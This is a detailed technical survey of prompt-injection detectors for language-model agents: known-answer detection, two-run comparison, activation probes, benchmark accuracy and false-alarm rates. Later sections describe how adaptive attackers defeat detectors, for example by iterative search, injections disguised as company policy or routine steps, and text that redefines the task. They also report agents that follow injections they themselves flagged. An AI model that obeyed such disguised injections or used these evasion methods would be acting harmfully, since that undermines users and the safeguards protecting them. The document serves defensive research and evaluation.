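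Known-answer detection works only if the detection model is easy to divert. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the method on six models in *BASIS*. On Gemma2-2B it separated attacked inputs from clean ones almost perfectly. On Qwen3-8B it did no better than chance, because the model repeated the string whether or not the text contained an injection. They concluded that the method measures how susceptible a model is to injection, not whether the text contains one. So ordinary models become worse at detecting injections this way as developers make them more resistant.

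DataSentinel solves this by making the detection model more vulnerable on purpose. Its training is a game between a defender, who adjusts g, and a simulated attacker, who writes contaminated text x′. The attacker tries to maximise

A(x′) = −ℓ(k, g(s, x′)) − α · ℓ(y, f(u, x′))

The loss ℓ is small when a model is likely to produce the output named first in the brackets. To make A large, the attacker needs both losses to be small. The detection model g must still repeat the string k, so that the text passes as clean. Meanwhile f, the application's own model, must produce the attacker's chosen output y despite the application's instruction u. The weight α balances these two aims. The defender's problem is then

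min over g of [ mean of (max over x′ of A(x′)) + β · mean of ℓ(k, g(s, x)) ]

The first mean covers many pairs of legitimate and injected tasks, and the second covers clean texts x. The total is small only when g omits the string from its output for contaminated text and includes it for clean text. A larger β puts more weight on avoiding false alarms.

The α term does not contain g, so it never changes g directly. It constrains the simulated attacker. Without it, the attacker could win with text that passes the detector only because the text no longer contains a working injection.

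Solving this problem exactly is impractical, so the training alternates between two steps. In each round, the program holds g fixed while it searches for injected text that does well against it, then holds that text fixed while it updates g. Over many rounds, g learns to leave the secret string out of its output even for injections that evaded its earlier versions. The simulated attacker knows the string, which a real attacker would not, so g trains against a stronger attacker than it should face in use.

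A model that easily fails to repeat the string may also fail when the text contains no injection. Zou and colleagues report that DataSentinel flagged every clean text in two sets of long documents. The method also depends on the injection giving the model a different task. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that DataSentinel is less effective when the attacker wants the same task done with a different answer. For example, a spammer might alter a message until a model that filters spam accepts it as legitimate, and the message need not contain any instruction.

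### Comparing two runs

MELON detects injections by checking an agent's next action. That action normally depends on the user's request. Once an injection has taken over the agent, the action depends mainly on the text the agent retrieved, so the agent would do much the same thing if the user had requested something else.

At each step, MELON runs the model twice. The original run includes the user's request, the agent's earlier actions and everything its tools have returned. The masked run keeps only the tool results and replaces the user's request with a neutral prompt that normally requires no tools. Suppose a user wants a summary of the morning's email, and one message tells the agent to search for bank statements. If both runs produce that search, the email must have prompted it, because the masked run did not contain the user's request.

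Comparing the two outputs directly caused errors, so Zhu and colleagues made several changes. Without a user's request, the model tended to imitate the tool use it saw in the results and make arbitrary calls. The neutral prompt and two worked examples discourage this. The runs also differ in timing, because in the original run the model may work on the user's task before it turns to the injection, while in the masked run it turns to the injection immediately. MELON therefore stores every tool call from the masked run and compares each new call in the original run with all of them. It ignores the model's text around the calls, because that text can vary even when the calls are identical.

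MELON raises an alert if, for any call c in the original run and any stored call h,

φ(c) · φ(h) / (|φ(c)| |φ(h)|) > θ

The function φ converts a call into a vector. The left side is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is close to 1 for similar calls. The operator chooses the threshold θ.

Zhu and colleagues decided against the simpler rule of raising an alert whenever the masked run makes any tool call. Many injections that trigger a call in the masked run fail to divert the original run, and an alert in those cases would interrupt an agent that was doing its job correctly.

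Because MELON compares only tool calls, it can't detect an injection that just changes the wording of a summary, such as the one about tulips. False alarms seem likely when a user tells an agent to carry out the instructions in a document, such as a manager's list of tasks, since both runs may then make the same calls. The masked run also roughly doubles how often the agent calls its model.

### Probes on internal activations

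PIShield reads the residual stream, a vector that the model holds for each token and that every layer adds to. Zou and colleagues take the vector h for the last token of the suspect text, which combines information from all the earlier tokens, and calculate

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

where p is the probability of an injection, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. They trained the probe on 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 texts with inserted instructions. They tried every layer and kept the one whose vectors gave the best accuracy on examples outside the training set.

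The language model stays unchanged and generates no text, so each check takes a single forward pass, in which the model processes the text once. In their own tests, Zou and colleagues found that PIShield uses about one twenty-third of the computing resources that DataSentinel does. But the operator needs access to the model's activations, which a customer who uses a closed model over the internet does not have. That customer can run the probe on a small open model, but the probe then measures that model's response to the text rather than the response of the model behind the application.

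PIShield also assumes that ordinary data contains no instructions. But recipes and help pages often contain instructions, and so do emails, because people write to each other to request things. Its clean training texts came from Wikipedia and the data portions of an instruction dataset, which probably contain fewer requests than emails do.

BASIS uses attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes when a model processes a later one. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head has its own weights. For each head, BASIS adds up the weight that the last token of the input gives to the developer's instruction, S_ins, and to the untrusted data, S_data, and calculates

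ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a head gives 0.3 of its attention to the instruction and 0.1 to the data, ρ is about 0.75. If an injection reverses those two figures, ρ falls to about 0.25.

BASIS feeds the ratios from all the heads into two linear probes. The existence probe estimates the probability that the data contains an injection, and the breach probe estimates the probability that the model will follow it. Qin and colleagues trained the breach probe only on attacks, each labeled by whether the model had followed it. BASIS rejects an input only if both probabilities exceed their thresholds. On Qwen3-8B, the existence probe relied on about 10 heads per task and the breach probe on 100–300, with little overlap, so the two predictions seem to depend on different parts of the model.

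### Presence and compromise

A model can ignore an injection in the text it reads. In one of Qin and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B resisted 322 of 500 attacks. A detector that rejected all 500 inputs would have prevented the model from completing its legitimate task in those 322 cases.

There is still a case for rejecting all injections, including those that fail. A failed injection may reveal a hostile sender, and letting the text through is safe only if the breach probe is right. In Qin and colleagues' tests of that task, at most 3.8% of all attacks both succeeded and got past BASIS. That rate may be acceptable for a chatbot that sorts reviews, but probably not for an agent that can make payments.

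In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) investigated which of these two things existing methods measure. They adapted five methods to a common prompt format and ran them on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Each model received 2,000 attacks and 1,000 benign prompts, with labels separating the trusted task from the external content. Another language model judged whether each response had followed the injection, and counted 800 successful attacks on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

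Gupta and Tembey evaluated each method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign prompt. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. They calculated AUROC separately for successful and failed attacks, using the same benign prompts both times.

| Method | What it reads | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
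|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Loss of attention to the trusted instruction | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | The model's state just before it responds | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | Resemblance of the external text to a system prompt | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| PIShield | Residual stream at the last token | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
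| J-lens | Attack-related concepts in the activations | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

On both models, Attention Tracker, the exposure probe and the role probe were better at distinguishing successful attacks from benign prompts than at distinguishing failed attacks from benign prompts. PIShield and the J-lens, which Anthropic developed to read out the concepts a model is ready to express, were better at distinguishing failed attacks. On Gemma, the J-lens barely distinguished successful attacks from benign prompts.

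Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection leaves a strong sign but is easy for the model to reject, while a subtler one leaves a weaker sign and influences the response more. To follow an injection, a model has to draw on the injected text as it begins its answer, and Attention Tracker measures something close to that. The role probe's result fits what Ye and colleagues, who developed the method, found earlier. In their work, attacks succeeded more often when a model's activations represented the text as coming from the wrong source.

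The exposure probe does not fully fit this explanation. Its developers trained it to recognise that an agent has met an injection, whether or not the agent obeys, but it did better on successful attacks. A probe's performance evidently depends on more than what it learned to predict. Gupta and Tembey warn that wording, length or type of attack could also explain some of the differences.

Their choice of attacks adds to this doubt. To get more successes, they replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions, all made by adding a similar directive. These make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, so a method could do well there by responding to the added wording. But the pattern is the same on Qwen, where they make up only 53 of 800, so the added wording can't be the whole explanation. The study also covers only two models of similar size and one prompt format, and adapting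 the methods may have changed what they measure.

A more direct test leaves out the benign prompts and compares successful attacks with failed ones. Gupta and Tembey report such a test from BASIS, in which the existence score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707, while a probe trained on the outcomes averaged 0.953. They also cite an experiment by Dong and colleagues on Qwen3-8B. In 47% of the 634 turns where an agent met an injection and the exposure probe flagged it, the model explicitly recognised the risk but did not defend against it.

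A team therefore needs a detector of presence to find and remove malicious pages, but would do better with a detector of compromise, such as MELON or a breach probe, to stop an agent before it obeys an injection.

### Cost, access and assumptions

A product can combine these designs, for example by running a small classifier on every page and a slower prompted detector on the doubtful ones.

| Design | Extra cost per input | Access needed | Main assumption |
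|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Almost none | The text | Attacks use known phrases or forms |
| Fine-tuned classifier | One pass through a small model, or several for a long text | The text, and labelled examples for training | New attacks resemble the training examples |
| Prompted detector | One written answer from a general model; three for CourtGuard | The text, and any capable model | The model recognises attacks and does not obey the text it is judging |
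| Known-answer detection | One short answer from a detection model | The text; DataSentinel's training also needs the parameters of open models | An injection diverts the detection model from its task, and clean text does not |
| Comparing two runs | About one extra model call per step | The agent's requests, tool results and planned calls | A hijacked tool call does not depend on the user's request |
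| Probe | One forward pass, or very little if the application's own model is already processing the text | A model's internal activations, and labelled examples for training | Injections change the activations in a way that a linear classifier can detect |

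## How accurate are injection detectors on recorded attacks?

The best detectors of 2026 catch more than 95% of recorded injections from real web pages. They also flag from 1% to 25% of harmless pages, so most of their alerts are false when attacks are rare. Several detectors do far worse on data from sources missing from their training data.

### Building BrowseSafe++

The main evidence comes from BrowseSafe++, which Chen and colleagues published in October 2026. It contains 38,675 pairs of an attacked page and a clean control. Of the injections, 32,187 come from production websites that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The other 6,488 come from BrowseSafe, an earlier benchmark.

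After the vote by three large models, 58,036 of the production pages remained. To remove private information, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced names, addresses and brands with invented ones but left the layout and the injection alone. Claude Sonnet 5 then checked each page for real content and for plausibility, and people inspected about one page in ten. Pages that failed went back for rewriting, and the team dropped any that failed three rounds.

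Different agents read pages in different formats, so the team also converted each HTML page into Markdown (plain text with light markup for headings and links), an accessibility tree (the outline of a page that a browser builds for screen readers), and a screenshot. Sonnet 5 checked that the injection survived every conversion and that the control looked harmless in all four formats. Just over half of the 58,036 pages passed all the checks.

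About three quarters of the injections are in ordinary paragraphs, user posts or the body of shared documents. By contrast, Khodayari and colleagues found that 87% of injections on the public web were invisible to visitors. Part of the difference may be that a browser agent also opens mail and shared documents, which Common Crawl does not archive.

### Recall and false alarms

Chen and colleagues kept 9,175 pairs (18,350 pages) for testing and ran 16 models on them as prompted detectors. Each model received one page at a time with the same written policy, but without the user's task. Under the policy, models were to prefer a verdict of "safe" unless malicious intent was clear.

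The table gives results on HTML for some of these models and for BrowseSafe-Guard, the small classifier that the team trained on the other 29,500 pairs. Recall follows from the published accuracy, because the test has equal numbers of attacked and clean pages:

accuracy = (recall + 1 − FPR) / 2, so recall = 2 × accuracy − 1 + FPR

| Detector | F1 | FPR | Recall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.29 | 1.35% | 98% |
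| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55 | 14.32% | 97% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.32 | 20.99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.85 | 22.71% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.22 | 25.32% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.50 | 4.03% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.90 | 66.92% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.76 | 1.41% | 11% |

Most of the large models miss very few attacks and differ mainly in how many clean pages they flag. Opus 5.5 is the exception, since it misses one attack in five, but it raises far fewer false alarms than GPT-6 Astra.

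GPT-6 Astra has a higher F1 score than Opus 5.5 on this test set, in which half the pages contain attacks. But the ratio of recall to false positive rate is about 7 for GPT-6 Astra, 20 for Opus 5.5 and 73 for BrowseSafe-Guard, so Opus 5.5 would have the higher precision of the two large models at any base rate.

Refusals complicate the comparison. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify 42% of the attacked HTML pages and 18% of the clean ones. Its false positive rate is 6.53% on the clean pages it classified, but 23.57% if each refusal counts as a flag. The higher rate applies to a product that blocks any page its detector won't classify.

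BrowseSafe-Guard is also much cheaper, at about $0.18 per 1,000 pages on a rented processor. The frontier models cost between $18.95 and $180.61.

### The same page in another format

BrowseSafe-Guard's false positive rate rises from 1.35% on HTML to 7.40% on Markdown and 5.77% on accessibility trees, and its F1 falls to about 93. Chen and colleagues report a stricter threshold for each format that keeps the false positive rate at or below 1.24%. Recall at these thresholds, calculated the same way as before, is 97% on HTML but about 84% on the other two formats.

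HTML may contain more evidence than Markdown because it shows where a passage sits in the page's code. Alternatively, inserting an injection into a rewritten page may leave an artifact in the code that a classifier could learn and that conversion to Markdown would remove. The published scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Format affects the detection of some attacks more than others. In Markdown, recall fell by 14–16 percentage points for injections that give the model a new role, advertise a tool or override the user's preferences, but by only 4 points for those that openly tell the model to ignore its instructions.

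A detector can read the same page in several formats. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model, caught 73.7% of attacks in its best single format and 87.7% when a flag in any of the three text formats counted as a detection. But this rule also combines the false alarms from all three.

Screenshots are harder for most prompted models. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 dropped from 78.43 on accessibility trees to 37.53 on screenshots. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest F1 of the four prompted models tested, 78.70, but flagged 28% of clean screenshots. A version of BrowseSafe-Guard trained on images reached an F1 of 93.32 and flagged 6.08% of clean screenshots.

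### One attacked page in a thousand

Accuracy can be a poor measure when one outcome is rare. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) gives an example from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge in which people attacked an email assistant. In the first phase, 0.814% of submissions fully succeeded, so a program that always predicted failure would have been right 99.2% of the time.

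Suppose an agent reads 100,000 web pages and 100 of them contain an injection. This rate of one in a thousand is an assumption, because nobody has published the rate for ordinary browsing by agents. Based on the HTML results from BrowseSafe++, the detectors would perform as follows.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98 | about 1,350 | 6.8% |
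| BrowseSafe-Guard, stricter threshold | 97 | about 830 | 10.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80 | about 4,030 | 1.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97 | about 14,300 | 0.7% |

Even with the best detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, about 14 of every 15 alerts would be false. For half of its alerts to be real, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%, one fourteenth of its current rate. If injections were as rare as Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web, 8 pages per million, about one alert in 1,700 would be real.

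A second detector could check the pages that the first one flags. If Opus 5.5 checked BrowseSafe-Guard's alerts, and the two made their mistakes independently, both would flag about 78 attacks and 54 harmless pages, a precision of 59%. The real result would probably be worse, because a page that one detector misclassifies is likely to be misclassified by another. Opus 5.5 would read fewer than 1,500 pages instead of 100,000.

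Many products block flagged pages without an analyst's review, so the user loses information when the detector raises a false alarm. Chen and colleagues measured this effect by using BrowseSafe-Guard to screen pages for an agent that reads Markdown. It blocked 6.93% of clean pages, and the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed fell from 97.85% to 91.21%.

### Recognising an injection and following it anyway

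The same team ran 15 of the models as agents. Each model received an attacked page, a legitimate task and simulated tools for actions such as sending email. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the agent's answer or tool calls complied with the injection. Models followed an injection in 11,035 cases. In 8,182 of these cases (74.15%), the same model flagged the injection in the separate detection test.

The models didn't follow the injection in most of the runs, which numbered up to 137,625 (15 models on 9,175 attacked pages), so the 74% doesn't mean that they follow most of the injections they recognise. Their accuracy and FPR on Markdown, the format used for this comparison, imply that they recognised roughly 78% of all injections on average, only slightly more than the 74% they recognised among the injections they followed. The comparison is rough because it pools models that differ widely, but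 it gives little reason to think that recognising an injection protects an agent from it.

Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages and Opus 5.5 on 15.83%, compared with 1.97% for GPT-5.5 and 1.59% for GPT-6 Astra. When used as detectors, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 have nearly the same recall, so no one could have predicted from their recall which would make the safer agent.

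Two features of the experiment probably raised these numbers. The agent's instructions were to complete everything the request needed without pausing for confirmation. The judge also counted partial compliance, such as adopting an answer format specified in the injection, even if the agent did the user's task correctly.

### Attacks missing from BrowseSafe++

The browser agent's classifier or regular expressions had flagged every production page used for training or testing. The measured recall therefore covers only attacks that these older detectors could find, and recall on all attacks is probably lower.

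The vote removed more of the difficult cases, because it excluded any injection that most of the voting models failed to recognise. GPT-5.5 was both a voter and a tested model, and the other two voters, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, come from the same families as tested models. This probably makes the prompted detectors look better than they are.

BrowseSafe-Guard had a different advantage, because it was trained on pages from the same agent as the test pages, with labels from the same voters and rewriting by the same models. The prompted detectors had only the written policy. The F1 gap between 98 and 92 therefore reflects both a better method and more familiar data. Because the team recorded when each injection appeared, someone could run a harder test by training on older attacks and testing on later ones. Attacks change over time. For example, the share that give the model a new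 role rose from 21.4% in the last quarter of 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026.

The false-positive rates come from control pages, which are rewritten copies of pages that once held an injection. These controls are not a random sample of the web, so the rates on ordinary pages could be higher or lower. Several of the researchers also work for Perplexity, which makes a browser agent and has an interest in showing that it can screen pages cheaply.

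### Datasets the detector has never seen

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much familiar data inflates a detector's score. He combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 texts, including injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests and harmless prompts, and trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. In the usual test, texts from every dataset appear in both the training and the test portions. Fomin also left out each dataset in turn, training a probe on the others and testing it on the one left out.

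The AUROC fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 on unseen datasets. On four models the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Performance on some datasets fell by more than the average. When the training data included emails from the Enron archive, the probe correctly passed 99.2% of other Enron emails. When it didn't, the probe passed only 82.6%, flagging about one harmless email in six. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the attacks in the InjecAgent dataset without having trained on it, while a probe on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

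Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so a probe can get the right answer by recognising which dataset a text came from. Fomin showed that this is easy by training another classifier to identify the source dataset with up to 96.6% accuracy.

To look for such shortcuts, he used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into features that ideally each represent one concept. The probe gives each feature j a weight w_j. Fomin retrained the probe without each dataset i in turn and calculated

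r_j = minimum over i of (w_j without dataset i / w_j with all datasets)

The value is near 1 if a feature stays useful whichever dataset is left out, and near zero or below if its usefulness depends on one dataset. For example, a feature that responds to email formatting may indicate harmless text only because the Enron emails are all harmless. Fomin counted any feature below 0.5 as a shortcut, which covered 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. Other reasonable cut-offs give between 14% and 56% on Llama.

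The evidence does not establish that these features cause the drop in performance. Removing the 14 shortcuts on Llama changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features carried the same information. Seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on their training data also failed to close the gap.

Fomin then tested three existing detectors on indirect injections in emails, tables and code. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3%, Meta's LlamaGuard caught 27.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to act as a detector, caught 7.1%. Fomin's own probe caught 66.7% on unseen datasets, but its false positive rate was 6.8%, compared with 0.4–4.4% for the others. He works for Zenity, a company that sells security for agents.

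The 7% is weak evidence about prompted detection by current models, because Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024. It also did badly on BrowseSafe++, where GPT-6 Astra caught nearly everything. Fomin's results on prompt wording are more widely relevant. The same model caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, depending on which of four versions of the prompt it was given. With the version that reached 93%, which told it to act as a security analyst, it also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset. The BrowseSafe++ results for prompted detectors come from a single policy text, so they might change considerably with another one.

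*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) gives a more extreme example of dependence on test data. Its detector, which looks for a change of writing style within a document, scored a perfect F1 on synthetic documents Munirathinam had generated for the purpose. Its F1 was zero on 50 business documents made in a different way, with reworded injections.

### Detectors inside an agent

An agent's detector often screens the results of tool calls. These are lists, records and brief confirmations, which look nothing like web pages or chatbot prompts. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared 15 released detectors on such text. He used AgentDojo, which tests agents on office, banking and travel tasks, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Both include the correct sequence of tool calls for every task. Liu ran these calls without any language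 model or attack, so he knew all the results were harmless. He then planted injections in the data, repeated the calls, and labelled a result as injected if it differed from the clean version.

He also tested the detectors on BIPIA, an older benchmark that inserts instructions into emails, tables and code. The table shows each detector's false alarms on AgentDojo at its default threshold, then its recall on each benchmark with the threshold set to give a 1% FPR on that benchmark. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of its harmless results.

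| Detector | AgentDojo FPR | Tasks blocked | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

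PIGuard is the best detector on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. It gave the maximum attack score to a message confirming that a password had been updated. If a team chose PIGuard for its BIPIA score, their agent would fail most of its tasks at the default threshold, and at a stricter threshold the detector would miss almost every AgentDojo injection.

Liu found that the detectors' training data explained much of these results. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also included 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short standalone prompts. Inside tool results, PIGuard caught those 53 attacks no more often than attacks missing from its training data (52.1% against 55.8%). Liu found no overlap between Horizon-Labs' training data and the benchmarks, but that data did contain text in the form that agents read. So for these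 two detectors, the form of the training text mattered more than whether it included the attack's exact words. Liu could audit only these two because the other developers haven't published enough of their training data.

False alarms were more predictable, since a detector that flagged many harmless tool results on AgentDojo usually did so on τ-bench too. A team can therefore learn a good deal by running a detector on its own agent's harmless tool results, which requires no attacks.

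### Harmless text that resembles an attack

NotInject, Li and Liu's set of 339 harmless sentences containing words typical of attacks, tests a narrower cause of false alarms. A third of the sentences contain one such word, a third contain two and a third contain three. In 2024, the first version of Prompt Guard flagged 99% of them, and ProtectAI's classifier flagged 43%. GPT-4o flagged 13%, as did Li and Liu's own classifier, which they later renamed PIGuard. Llama Guard 3 flagged almost none, but it caught only 28% of real attacks in their other tests, so a good score on NotInject alone is weak evidence that a detector works.

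Newer models raise fewer false alarms. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard, a general safety classifier, flagged none of the harmless sentences with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three. For Granite, another safety classifier, the rate rose from 1.8% to 10.6%. These increases suggest that individual words still affect the verdict. False alarms on NotInject also rose, from 0.9% to 3.8%, when Munirathinam added a detector that recognises reworded versions of known attacks.

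A language model wrote the NotInject sentences, and people may write about security differently, so Shire and Kim (2026) collected harmless prompts on security topics from public datasets for *PIDS-Bench*. One of their detectors had an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data but flagged about a third of these prompts. Because they chose the prompts to provoke mistakes, this rate is not an estimate of the FPR in normal use. It may be close to what a security team would see with its own mail and documents.

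Shire and Kim tried the usual remedy of adding harmless look-alikes to the training data. This almost eliminated false alarms on look-alikes written for the benchmark but left most of the false alarms on prompts from public datasets, even when they added more examples. They also tried every threshold on three kinds of classifier, but none combined an F1 of at least 0.95 with an FPR of 10% or less on the public prompts. The lowest average FPR with an F1 that high was 22.6%. Shire and Kim did not test whether training on harmless prompts from the same public sources would reduce the FPR.

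## What happens when the attacker adapts to the detector?

An attacker who can revise an injection after each failure gets past most of the detectors tested this way, often within a few dozen attempts. A good detector still slows the attacker down and stops most unrevised injections. Two groups of developers report that their detectors withstand adaptive attacks, but they ran those attacks themselves.

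### A loop of four steps

Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as a loop. The attacker proposes candidate injections, scores them by trying them on the system, selects the most promising, and updates how it produces new ones. Either a person or a program can run this loop. In one automated version, a language model reads the results of earlier attempts and writes new candidates. Another model rates how close each attempt came to succeeding, because a record of failures alone doesn't show which attempts are worth building on.

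A detector with a fixed threshold is open to this kind of search. If f(x) is the detector's score for a text x and τ is the threshold, the attacker needs a text for which

f(x) ≤ τ and the agent carries out the injected instruction

High recall on recorded attacks doesn't stop an attacker, who needs only one text that gets past the detector and still works. The attacker can word the same request in an enormous number of ways and learns from each query whether the detector blocks that wording. If the system also returns the score, the attacker can tell when a blocked version came closer to passing than the last one and continue with similar changes.

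Trying many versions of an attack helps the attacker even without feedback from the detector. Suppose every version would work on the agent, and each has an independent 2% chance of getting past a detector with a recall of 98%. The chance that at least one of 64 versions gets past is then 73%. That figure is too high for real attempts, which are not independent, because a detector that blocks one text will probably block a slight rewording of it. But an attacker who does get feedback can use it to improve the odds of each version as the attack goes on.

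### Twelve defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Three were special prompts, three trained the model to resist attacks, four were separate detectors, and two, DataSentinel and MELON, depended on the attacker not knowing part of the test. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

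A defence trained on fixed attacks did no better than the rest against adaptive ones. MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's recorded attacks, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time.

The team used white-box access against only one defence, a prompt meant to stop jailbreaks, because they consider current gradient-based attacks on text unreliable. Their other attacks came from a search program, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, and a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

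The search program attacked the four detectors and MELON on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 800 attempts at each. When it attacked a detector, it received the verdict and the confidence score. The table gives results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for one column for GPT-5 Mini. The recorded attack is AgentDojo's standard injection, and the median counts only the scenarios in which the search succeeded.

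| Defence | ASR, recorded attack | ASR, search | Median attempts | Legitimate tasks completed | ASR, search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% |

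PIGuard resisted best, but an agent protected by it completed only about half as many legitimate tasks as an undefended one. This fits Liu's finding that PIGuard flags nearly 30% of harmless tool results in AgentDojo. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would remain as resistant if it were tuned to an acceptable false-positive rate.

PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced the success of the recorded attack, so adaptation can't be the main reason they failed. PIGuard and MELON are better examples of how a static test can mislead, because both stopped the recorded attack completely, but the search defeated them in most scenarios.

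Without any detector, GPT-5 Mini resisted the recorded attack, but the search succeeded against it in 75% of scenarios. Adding PromptGuard made no difference. PIGuard and Model Armor lowered the rate. The team expects that a larger search budget, such as several searches run in parallel, would raise it again, but they did not test this.

### DataSentinel and MELON

Against DataSentinel, the attacker model had to produce injected text that passed as clean and made an application do the wrong classification task, such as sorting messages into spam and normal when the application had asked for their sentiment. The text passed as clean in every case, and the application carried out the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. The attacker model's early attempts failed outright, but partway through training a few partly worked, and the model quickly refined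 those.

The successful text redefined the original task instead of openly replacing it. DataSentinel's developers had acknowledged a similar weakness. The simulated attacker used to train DataSentinel evidently never produced anything like this text.

MELON looks for tool calls that appear in both of its runs, but the search program found injections that produced the malicious call only in the run containing the user's real request. On Llama 3.3 70B, the program succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about how MELON works and in 95% with a full description.

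### Five hundred people against one program

Nasr and colleagues could compare the contest participants with the search program on 29 combinations of scenario, defence and model. The program succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one participant succeeded in each.

The comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario while the program had a single run with no restart. The humans' 100% is their combined success rate. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program, so the program was about as good as a committed individual.

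The contest also shows that the average success rate of submissions is a poor measure of a defense. With MELON protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without MELON. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was higher with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%), though PromptGuard is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The team warns that participants ranged from experts to beginners and that some may have submitted the same attack repeatedly, so the rates depend heavily on who tried what.

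### Injections that read like office mail

Many of the successful injections were disguised as company policy or as a routine step the assistant had to take before it could finish the user's task. Nasr and colleagues argue that a detector can't flag such text, especially out of context, without also flagging much harmless text.

Suppose 500 messages in a mailbox contain a genuine request for some routine step, and one contains an injection worded the same way. A detector that reads only the text can't distinguish the injection from the genuine requests. If it flags all 501 messages, it catches the attack, but with a precision of 0.2%.

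Adding more detectors of the same kind doesn't solve this. The team reports that its attacks also got past several guardrails combined. The search program tried other languages, encodings, document formats and disguises, and the team noticed no entirely new strategies.

### BrowseSafe-Adapt

Chen and colleagues ran a later test on models from 2025 and 2026, using the injections they had collected for BrowseSafe++. Their program, BrowseSafe-Adapt, places an agent in a sandbox with simulated tools, files, messages and private data. It first tries the injection as it appeared on a real website. If the attack fails, one language model examines the run to find out why, and a second rewrites the injection. The second model can change the wording, format or position of the injection but not the user's request or the rest of the page. The program stops when the attack succeeds or after 64 attempts.

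The team ran it on 1,024 tasks against each of seven agents. The third and fourth columns separate attacks that only had to change the agent's answer from those that had to change something in the sandbox, and the last column covers both.

| Agent | ASR, recorded injection | ASR, up to 64 attempts, answer only | ASR, up to 64 attempts, change in the sandbox | ASR, up to 64 attempts, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
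| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 40.57% | 7.90% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 81.43% | 28.52% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 86.00% | 59.45% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 96.86% | 83.51% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 98.00% | 82.13% | 93.55% |
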